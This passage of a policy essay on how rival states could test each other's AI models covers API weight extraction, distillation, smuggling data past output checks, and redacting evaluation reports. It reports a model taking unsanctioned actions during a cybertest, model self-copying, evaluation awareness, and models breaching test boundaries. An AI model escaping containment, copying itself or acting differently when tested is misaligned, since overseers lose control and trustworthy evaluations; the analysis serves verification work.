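Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* reported that the board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance" in 2018. One reason was that the centre could not routinely match the source code it inspected to the software in British networks. Huawei compiled the software itself and delivered the resulting binaries. To check a binary, the centre had to compile its own copy from the source and compare the two. The board wanted the centre to be able to do this for products across Britain, according to a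 quotation in Commsrisk. Like checking an enclave's software, this requires repeatable (or reproducible) builds, which Huawei's process did not reliably provide. Without them, the networks might have been running different code from the code the centre inspected. The board also found that Huawei had too little control over important software from other suppliers, according to Capacity Media.

The 2019 report again gave only limited assurance and described further technical problems, but it ruled out Chinese state interference as their cause, as Li and Soo reported. The law firm Skadden (2019) called the report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's products that any national government had yet made.

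By the 2020 report, the centre had matched source code to binary for eight product builds. This was progress, because it showed that the centre had inspected the software those products ran. But each match took a special project, because Huawei's normal process still did not produce repeatable builds, and the centre had evaluated 42 products in 2019 alone. Britain's four mobile operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, so the centre had to repeatedly analyse what was nominally one product.

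The centre found serious flaws in equipment for home and office connections that same year. Huawei's fix introduced another major problem, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. This was a judgement about the pattern of mistakes, because a deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one. Attackers who find either kind can use it.

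The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 report described steady progress on individual problems, including matching source code to binaries, but no overall improvement in quality. It also disclosed that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined. The board insisted that the choice belonged to the NCSC alone. E should want the same right, because a host that chooses what an examiner sees can steer it away from problems.

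### How the two arrangements compare

| | TikTok | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | TikTok | Huawei |
| Who wrote the code | ByteDance | Huawei |
| Where reviewers held it | Oracle's centres and servers in the United States | The centre in Banbury |
| Who compiled it | Oracle, under the plan | Huawei, with the centre trying to match the result |
| Who reported the findings | Oracle, to the government, under the draft | The oversight board, in public every year |
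| What overtook it | A 2024 law that demanded a sale | A change in British policy in 2020 |

Both governments changed course without announcing that reviewers had found a deliberate back door. The United States rejected TikTok's plan before anyone could see the results of a full review. In Britain, the review worked well and produced years of evidence of poor engineering. American sanctions then forced Huawei to replace components, which gave the centre unfamiliar products to check. In July 2020 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The oversight board had no part in that decision, and the centre was still working when the board reported in June 2021.

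The British arrangement gave the public much better evidence than the American one. The board, including its Huawei member, unanimously approved the 2020 and 2021 reports and published them without a secret annex. In the American case, Oracle's three-year estimate came out in a lawsuit.

### What carries over to AI models

Code review would help E check the ordinary software around H's model, such as the filters, the request-routing rules and the logging system. A third party that both states accept could inspect this software, compile it and control its release, as Oracle was to do for TikTok. This would avoid the problem Banbury had for years in confirming that the deployed software matched the reviewed source code. H and E would still need a rule for urgent fixes, because H may have to block a new jailbreak within hours. The rule could let H release such a fix immediately, provided that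 H withdraws it if it later fails review.

Unlike with source code, E cannot learn what a model will do by reading its weights. E also cannot check the weights the way Banbury checked a binary, by reproducing them from the source. E would have to repeat the training from H's data and code, which would cost as much as building the model, and small differences between runs would probably still produce different weights. E therefore has to test the finished weights directly, then confirm that the deployed model uses them by one of the methods described earlier.

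Model updates are also harder to review than code updates. A programmer's update leaves most lines unchanged, so reviewers can concentrate on the ones that changed. Further training can shift nearly every weight slightly, and the size of the shift doesn't show whether the model has learned something dangerous.

Huawei let the centre hold its source code in Britain, but H could hardly let E hold its weights, because a thief would need little more than rented chips to use them. Someone who stole Huawei's code would still need equipment to run it on and years of engineering to compete. Banbury's staffing would also be hard to copy, because E has no legal authority over people who work in H.

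Both companies accepted expensive and intrusive reviews because they wanted to keep selling in a large market. If E's market is too small to give it that leverage, E will have to offer H something else it wants, perhaps the right to inspect E's own models.

H and E should also agree in advance on what counts as a satisfactory result. TikTok's witnesses considered a review sufficient if it reduced risk to the level accepted elsewhere in the industry, while the government wanted assurance against a hostile state. For the virology test, the two states could agree on a maximum success rate, how much fine-tuning E may do before the test, and what H must change if the model exceeds that rate.

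## What can still leak to the examiner

Residual leakage is whatever an examiner can still carry away from a test after the host has put its protections in place. H could lose four things:

- The weights, which would let E run the model itself.
- A working imitation, which E could make by training its own model on the answers of H's model.
- Knowledge of how H built the model, including its architecture, training data and training methods.
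- Knowledge of how to defeat the safeguards, such as a prompt that gets past the filters.

H can repair some of the damage from a leaked jailbreak by changing its filters, but it cannot take back leaked weights, an imitation of its model or knowledge of its methods.

### RUSI's map of the risks

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published an attempt by Hurel and colleagues to match each kind of access with the risks it creates. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and identified seven categories of risk: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a company trained its model to build a similar one. Model theft includes copying the weights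 and imitating the model using its answers. Copying and imitation are better treated separately because they need different defences.

The matrix rates a kind of access "high" for a risk if an attack would be much harder without it, "medium" if the access helps noticeably, and "low" if it helps only indirectly. These are the ratings closest to H's four losses:

| What the examiner can use | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Jailbreaks |
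|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | High |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Low |

Even ordinary question-and-answer access gets one "high" rating, because people find jailbreaks that way. But the ratings measure how much the access helps an attacker, not how much damage the attack would do. Losing the weights would be far worse for H than a jailbreak it can fix quickly, even if both risks are rated "high".

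Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The Google-supported project left out government examiners, so it covers states as likely thieves but not as examiners, whereas H would suspect E, its examiner, of being a thief. H should probably assume higher risks than those in the matrix, because an evaluation company caught stealing would lose its business and E would not.

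### Why the amount of data is a poor guide

Suppose E's examiners go home with a 10-megabyte report. H's weights fill one terabyte, so even if every byte of the report were stolen, it could carry at most

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

of the model. E would need 100,000 such reports to get all of it.

Raw activations take up far more space than a report. To keep the numbers round, take 50 layers with 10,000 activations each, rather than the 60 layers of 7,000 assumed earlier. At two bytes per activation, each layer produces 20 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens produce

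20 kilobytes × 50 layers × 1,000,000 tokens = 1 terabyte.

E could not run the model with a terabyte of activations, but a connection that can carry this much data could carry the weights too. If E's program sent back weights labelled as activations, H would see about the volume of data it expected.

A strict cap on volume therefore protects the weights well, as long as E needs only scores and text. It does much less to prevent the other losses, because the number of layers fits in one byte and a jailbreak may fit in a sentence. If E takes home a linear probe with 10,000 coefficients, anyone can count them and learn how wide the layer is. Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting, warns in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

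### What researchers recovered through an API

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that outsiders could recover part of a closed model without any special access. They attacked five OpenAI models through the public API, with the company's permission.

The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer turns a model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The queries cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found the exact width for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those numbers and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layers of these two models would cost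 about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure.

If H's model is 10,000 activations wide and has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its last layer contains a billion weights, or a thousandth of the total. The attack would recover this layer only up to a mathematical transformation, so E would not get the original weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer.

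The attack is therefore a minor threat to the weights but a more serious threat to H's secrets about how it built the model, because a model's width often correlates with its total size, which companies usually don't disclose.

The attack combined two ordinary API features, token probabilities and a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. H could accidentally undo such a fix if it built a special interface for E that restored every feature H's public API restricts.

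### Imitation without the weights

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It requires no access to the other model's weights and can work with little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba. At 1,000 tokens each, the original answers would come to about 20 megabytes of text, or one fifty-thousandth the size of H's weights.

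Distillation does not copy everything a leading model can do, and the imitator still needs a lot of computing power. Distillation is better at transferring selected skills to a smaller model that costs less to run. That might be enough if E wanted only one skill from H's model.

Six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

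China rejected the accusations the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in the state newspaper Global Times that the advisory gave no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

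The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Nobody in this dispute denies that distillation is a standard technique that works through ordinary access. If H sells the public access to its model, E can already try to imitate it. A test adds to that risk only if E gets something customers don't, such as an unreleased model, a helpful-only version or the raw reasoning. The US agencies list extracting written reasoning among the more advanced tactics. E wants the same reasoning to look for signs of deception, so H cannot withhold it to prevent imitation without also withholding it from the examiner.

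### What each defence costs the test

H can cap the number of tokens E receives. E would need 3,000 attempts to bring its upper limit down to 0.1%, which is three million tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer. A cap of five million would allow those attempts and prevent a campaign that needs billions of tokens. It would not prevent a project like the one in Shanghai, which used about five million tokens if its answers were also 1,000 tokens long. The cap could also be too low for testing agents, which may use millions of tokens on a single long task.

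The US agencies also advise companies to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that are immediately used as heavily as possible, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected imitators. An examiner with one week of access will show the same pattern of use. If H's software flagged E as an imitator and began giving it worse answers, E would record a low virology score without any sign that something was wrong. H should exempt E's account from this defence. E can look for a crude violation of this exemption by asking the same harmless questions through an ordinary account and comparing the answers.

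Rounding the token probabilities would make the last layer harder to recover, but it can also destroy the evidence E wants. The earlier three-token answer had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05, giving an overall chance of 0.5%. If H rounds to one decimal place, the last probability becomes either 0.1 or 0, and E's estimate becomes either 1% or 0. Rounding to two decimal places would preserve this estimate, but a token with a probability of 0.004 would still round to 0 and appear impossible.

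Withholding the probabilities altogether would hamper E even more and might not protect H. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack still worked without them at roughly ten times the cost, and a state would hardly notice paying a few thousand dollars instead of a few hundred. H would do better to keep providing the probabilities and remove the setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Every version of the attack relied on that setting, though the team warned that other features might leak the same information. E can do without the setting in a virology test, especially if it can fine-tune the model.

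Carlini and colleagues also suggest disguising a model's width by adding meaningless dimensions to the last layer, and show that this can make GPT-2 look wider than it is. This should not affect E's scores much, but it is a bad fit for a test between rivals, because H would be giving false data to an examiner who is there to check whether H is honest.

A fixed output format gives H much stronger protection. H's software could release only a total score, or 300 pass-or-fail marks, with no free text in which E could hide anything. But then E could not read the answers, so it could not notice a strange one or correct a grading mistake. Fixed formats also protect the safeguards less than they protect the weights. If E sent in 300 attempted jailbreaks instead of virology questions, it would learn from the 300 marks which ones to use again.

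E can give up less if its analysis programs run next to the model and only their conclusions leave. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed such a setup and tested software for reading activations inside an enclave. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, the software ran on a model with about 744 billion weights, spread across eight H200 chips. The enclave made the work about a third slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. Most of the extra delay came from how the software had to run the model, and better software could probably remove some of it. Keeping the activations inside is worth the slowdown, and E would lose much more if access to internals were refused altogether. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about whether people could lose control of a model.

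H can also have someone read everything before it leaves, which works for short documents. At two minutes a page, a 100-page report takes a little over three hours, but ten megabytes of plain text, about 5,000 pages, would take one person 167 hours. Numbers are harder to review than text, because a reader can't tell whether the last digits of 10,000 probe coefficients contain a message. H can remove those digits, which leaves less room for a message and usually does little harm to the probe. The review delays E and, as with the notes from an on-site visit, shows H some of what E would prefer to keep secret.

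Finally, H can vet the examiners. The LLaMA leak of 2023 shows that vetting does little to protect the weights if each approved person gets a copy. Meta did not restrict what its approved researchers could do with the files, and Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors combined with inadequate protections. Remote testing, on-site testing and enclaves all avoid this failure because the examiner never receives a file to pass on.

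Vetting also cannot stop examiners from learning. Charnock and colleagues point out that examiners who review models for several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. E's six examiners would return to a state that may be building its own models. H could ask them to stay out of that work for two years but could not check whether they did. The rule would also make it harder for E to recruit good examiners, since the people who understand large models best usually want to work on them.

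Even a trustworthy examiner can have an account stolen. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large amounts of data. A thief could get in through an examiner's account in the same way. Setting the account to expire automatically when the test ends reduces this risk, and doesn't affect the examiner unless the test runs late. All these protections take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that AI companies may have few people who know how to run them.

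A capable model may also break through a weak boundary on its own during a test, so the protections have to hold against the model as well as the examiner.

### Which setup leaks least

The ranking in the table depends on these assumptions about each setup. In remote testing, E gets text, token probabilities and fine-tuning but cannot run its own code. On site, E has white-box access and H reads the notes that leave. The enclave is in a building that neither state controls, and it releases only pass or fail marks, and only to E.

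| What H could lose | Leaks least | In between | Leaks most | Basis for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Remote | On site | Enclave | Judgement |
| A working imitation | Enclave | On site | Remote | Published projects and US accusations for remote testing, otherwise judgement |
| How H built the model | Remote | Enclave | On site | An experiment for remote testing, the 2024 trial for enclaves, otherwise judgement |
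| How to defeat the safeguards | Remote | On site | Enclave | Judgement |

Remote testing protects the weights best because E's requests never reach the weights file. On-site testing ranks second because E's code can read every weight, but someone would have to carry a drive past H's guards to take them. The enclave ranks last because people with physical access to the machine can break the chips' protections, and here H does not control the building. An enclave on H's own premises would protect the weights at least as well as an on-site test, but it would put E's questions at greater risk. Hurel and colleagues looked for real examples of each risk, and the only case they found of weights leaking through approved outsiders was LLaMA, where Meta had sent out copies. That case supports keeping the weights away from examiners but does not help rank the three setups.

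The order for imitation is the most certain, because E cannot train a useful model on 38 bytes of marks. That order would change if the enclave released full answers, as it did in Google's pilot, because E could then collect training data almost as easily as through an interface. H could still limit the number of tokens, but it could not read the questions, so it could not tell a virology test from an attempt to copy the model's programming skills.

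On-site examiners learn the most about how H built its model, because they can study the architecture for two weeks and remember it. An enclave lets H black out parts of its code, but the researcher in the 2024 trial could see the whole architecture. Trask and colleagues still describe masking the architecture in larger systems as future work. In remote testing, the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models suggests that E might learn the model's width, which reveals much less than the whole design.

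H's safeguards are safest in remote testing because H can see the attacks and fix the weaknesses. E could also attack the released system through ordinary accounts, so a remote test of that system reveals little that E couldn't find anyway. On site, gradients would help E find attacks faster, and its examiners could memorise a short attack, though H's staff might see it on the screens. In an enclave, H never sees the attacks, so if E found ten jailbreaks, it could report nine and keep the tenth for its own intelligence service. The British and American institutes told Anthropic about the universal jailbreak they found, but they had good reason to want it fixed. H can avoid most of this risk by having E test the safeguards remotely and using the enclave only to test what the model can do.

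## When the host reviews and redacts the findings

H's reviewers will read the conclusions of E's report while checking it for leaked secrets, and H may want to change those conclusions too. E's government will still hear anything H removes from its own examiners, unless the test runs in an enclave that releases results only with H's approval. Other governments, H's customers and the public will have only the published text.

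### Secrets, facts and conclusions

A host that reviews a report before publication may be checking it for secrets, correcting facts or approving the conclusions.

When H checks the findings for secrets, it removes details such as the number of layers in the model or a jailbreak that still works. This is legitimate, and H probably wouldn't admit E's examiners without it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

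H can also reasonably ask for factual corrections, since E might have misread a setting and tested the wrong version. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. E should decide whether to accept each correction. Both sides can check the records if H points out that the score was 212 and not 221, but H is disputing the conclusion if it wants to replace "dangerous" with "advanced".

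If H has to approve the examiners' conclusions, the visit loses its value. E sent examiners because it was not satisfied with H's own assurances, and a report that needed H's approval would be another of those assurances.

But H can get the same result by checking for secrets if nothing limits what counts as a secret. Suppose E's draft reports that the helpful-only model, after fine-tuning, answered 212 of the 300 virology questions, and that a trained biologist could use the answers. H removes the score as commercially sensitive and the description of the answers as a danger to the public. Readers then learn only that E tested the model's knowledge of virology. H could also leave the conclusion in, remove all the evidence for it, and tell reporters that E had made an unsupported accusation.

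A host may mix security and reputational motives without noticing. Charnock and colleagues include damage to a company's reputation, if worrying behaviour becomes public, in their list of the security risks of deeper access. That damage is real, but E should not accept it as grounds for a redaction.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 30% of models have a serious problem and the examiner always finds it. Hosts suppress half of these findings, and the published reports show no sign of it. Out of 100 models, 70 have no problem and get a clean report. Of the 30 with a problem, 15 get a critical report and 15 get one that looks clean. For a reader with a clean report,

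P(problem | clean report) = 15 ÷ (70 + 15) ≈ 18%.

If hosts suppressed nothing, the answer would be zero. If they suppressed every bad finding, all 100 reports would look clean and the answer would be 30%, the same as with no test. Readers can't count unmarked deletions, so they also have to guess how often hosts suppress findings.

Now suppose hosts must mark every redaction, and that they also have honest reasons to redact 14 of the 70 reports on sound models.

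| What the reader sees | Models without a problem | Models with a problem | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem reported, nothing marked as removed | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| No problem reported, some passages marked as removed | 14 | 15 | 52% |
| Problem reported | 0 | 15 | 100% |

Readers can now fully trust an unmarked clean report. A host that hides a finding draws suspicion, but so do the 14 honest hosts.

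Hosts could make the marks useless by redacting something harmless in every report. All 70 sound models would then have marked reports, and the chance of a problem behind a marked report would fall back to 18%. The marks would become useful again if examiners could state whether the missing passages affect the conclusion.

These figures assume examiners find every problem. If they missed a fifth, about 8% of the models with clean reports (6 out of 76) would still have a problem, even if the host suppressed nothing.

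### The terms METR has worked under

METR, an American evaluation group, has tested models under several kinds of agreement and described many of them publicly. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group explained that it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and asked people not to call the work an audit.

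Some later agreements let METR publish but required it to submit its reports for approval. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the group had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

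In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them. They could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also leave silently at any point before approving the release of its information.

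A suppressed finding can make a report look clean. If a company leaves silently instead, there is no report to misread, but the public cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. E can avoid this problem by announcing the visit before it starts.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, so it contested relatively few redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. Companies can therefore soften a report even without formal power over its contents.

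METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to block criticism here.

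However, Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR saw them and, because of them, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was much more heavily redacted. After eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice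 as Fast* (2026) lists some of what METR could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can still check part of the result. METR's main benchmark analysis gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR used the redacted evidence to help choose within that range, so readers have to rely on its judgement where the public numbers are least precise.

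Even so, the public learned something it could not have got from Anthropic's own report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. The public version, released in August, described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording was accurate but understated the uncertainty. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

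Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and if so, publishing the information could have made the race more dangerous. But when a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in late November, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

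Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Redaction rules don't cover cancelled tests, so E's agreement should require the final report to list every planned test that H cancelled.

Anthropic's veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues came from an older agreement. On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, the company announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over their publication.

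### What government institutes publish

Government institutes also publish findings that a company would rather not see published. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on the test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute named the model and also criticized itself for giving it internet access.

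In October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Publishing separately is a good way to handle a dispute over conclusions. H could likewise publish its objections beside E's report without editing E's text.

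The American institute, CAISI, has disclosed less about its testing of unreleased models. Readers can't tell from its total of more than 40 evaluations how safe the models are or how many results it withheld.

In its guidance for evaluators, Canada's industry department, ISED, makes maximum transparency the default and lists three kinds of material to withhold: test sets with dangerous content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and questions that could end up in training data. All three are the examiner's own material, and the list doesn't include findings that would merely embarrass a developer.

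ISED also varies the amount of detail by audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments may get more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. E could publish how its biologists wrote and checked the 300 virology questions, along with a few invented examples, and keep the real questions private.

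### How statistical agencies check results

Statistical agencies let researchers study confidential tax, health and business records inside secure facilities. The researchers can run almost any analysis, but before each result leaves, trained staff check it for anything that would reveal an individual person or company. The staff do not decide whether a finding is correct or welcome.

Guidelines that European statistical offices drew up in 2010 include simple rules of thumb:

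- Each figure in a table should rest on at least 10 people or companies.
- The largest contributor should account for no more than half of a total.
- No cell should contain more than 90% of the people or companies in its row or column.
- A statistical model should have at least 10 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities it estimates.

If a researcher calculates the average pay of the three surgeons in one town, the result fails the first rule. The researcher can combine several towns until the average covers at least ten surgeons, which preserves the finding in less detail. Researchers can also argue that a result is safe even though it breaks a rule.

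H and E could copy two parts of this system. They could write their rules before either side knows the results and, where possible, make sensitive details vaguer instead of deleting them. For example, "Layer 23 of 60" could become "a layer in the first half of the model", which hides the architecture and leaves the finding intact.

The comparison has limits because an agency usually has little to gain from changing a study of surgeons' pay, whereas H has a lot to lose from a bad virology score. Checkers also can't use a minimum count of ten to decide whether a paragraph reveals a training method.

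### Terms that H and E could agree on

Agreeing on a fixed output format beforehand would limit leaks and also protect the main result, because H could not decide after a bad score that scores are secret. ISED's minimum contents would make a reasonable template: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. For a score of 212 out of 300, E would report about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 76%. A template would not cover unexpected findings, though. If the model tried to copy itself during the virology test, E would need a free-text section to report it, and H would want to review that section.

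In that section, every redaction should be visible and carry a reason, such as "architecture" or "working jailbreak", so that readers can check whether the reason fits the surrounding text. For example, "architecture" would be an implausible reason for a gap in a paragraph about virus cultures. But reasons can't always be precise. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret, so E may be able to publish only a table of broad categories.

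A neutral reviewer could compare the full text with the redacted one and reject deletions that protect only H's reputation. METR has played a similar role for Anthropic's own reports. It received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and later disclosed that it had seen five passages missing from the public version of another report. But Anthropic had agreed to work with METR. H and E would have to find a reviewer whom both trust, who understands large models well enough to recognise a real secret, and to whom H is willing to show it.

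A sealed copy of the full report, which a third state could store, would preserve the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The British committee's experience suggests that the parties should agree beforehand who may open the report and when, for example after a serious incident involving the model. E could also publish a hash of the full text before H's review begins, so that nobody can later substitute another version. E should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could work out a redacted score by trying all 301 possibilities and comparing the hashes.

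H needs a deadline for objections, or it could delay an unfavorable report until the model is obsolete. METR's four companies had one week to review the draft. H might need longer to consult its security services, but if it has not objected after, say, ten working days, E should be free to publish. A short deadline may lead a cautious host to redact everything it is unsure about. The agreement could therefore let redactions expire after a month unless H has justified them to the neutral reviewer.

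H might also revise its own documents in response to criticism. In May, METR (2026) reported that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR reviewed them too but kept its original review public and recommended that people read that one. H should be free to fix its mistakes, as long as E can keep the record of them.

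Finally, E's examiners should have the right to state, in a sentence H cannot edit, whether the redactions change the conclusion. This sentence reveals none of H's secrets, and in the earlier calculation it distinguished the 15 hidden problems from the 70 sound models even when every report had redaction marks.

The weakness of this arrangement is that readers must trust the examiner. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can tell good evaluators from lenient ones only if they can see the evidence. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. E, as a rival state, might instead be tempted to claim falsely that H had hidden a danger. H should insist that the neutral reviewer be allowed to open the sealed report and publish a ruling on any such claim.

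## Single tests and standing access across model updates

Even an unredacted report starts to go out of date the next time H changes its model. The AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot, and thinks the science is too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

In a one-off test, E examines one version of the model once. It can state that this version failed the virology questions on a given date, but that statement describes H's current model only until the next update. With repeated testing, E returns at agreed points, such as every six months or before each major release. It can report on the versions it tested but not on any that H released in between. Under standing access, E may test the current version whenever it likes without asking again. Until H ends the access, E can keep reporting that it has found no change up to its latest test.

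### How quickly a result decays

Suppose each update has a 5% chance of changing the property that E tested, for example by giving the model virology knowledge it used to lack. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one change after n updates is

1 − 0.95^n

After eight updates, this chance is 1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34, or about one in three. The table also shows the results for lower and higher chances per update.

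| Updates since the test | 1% per update | 5% per update | 20% per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 59% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% | 83% |
| 14 | 13% | 51% | 96% |

If each update has a 5% chance of changing the result, E would have to test again after every second update to keep the risk of a change below 10%. The original test may also have been wrong. If E was 90% sure of its result at the time of the test, then after eight updates it can be only about 60% sure that the result was right and hasn't changed since.

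The 5% is an assumption, and real updates differ greatly. One update might adjust the model's tone, and another might add a million biology papers to its training data. H knows which kind it is releasing, but E usually doesn't.

### What counts as an update

New weights are the clearest case, and E can detect them if it has a hash of the tested file and a trustworthy way to check the deployed one. But H can also change how its system behaves without changing the weights, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. Their examples include a new system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a looser filter, a different safety classifier and access to a new tool.

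Which changes matter depends on the claim. A new system prompt or filter can quickly invalidate a safeguard result, but it hardly affects what a helpful-only model can do. A new tool can affect both. If H connects its model to a search engine, the model may be able to look up a laboratory step it could not recall during E's test.

More computation at run time can also raise a model's ability. E's 300 failures put the success rate below about 1% per attempt. If H's product later makes 100 independent attempts at each question and can recognise the best one, a 1% rate becomes

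1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A test result can become outdated even when H has changed nothing. The AI Security Institute's reasons for retesting include outside developments, such as new software for running models as agents or a newly discovered way around safeguards.

H and E therefore need a written list of the changes that call for a new test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and lapse when any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in capability counts as material. H shouldn't decide this, because even a well-meaning company can misjudge its own updates.

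### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

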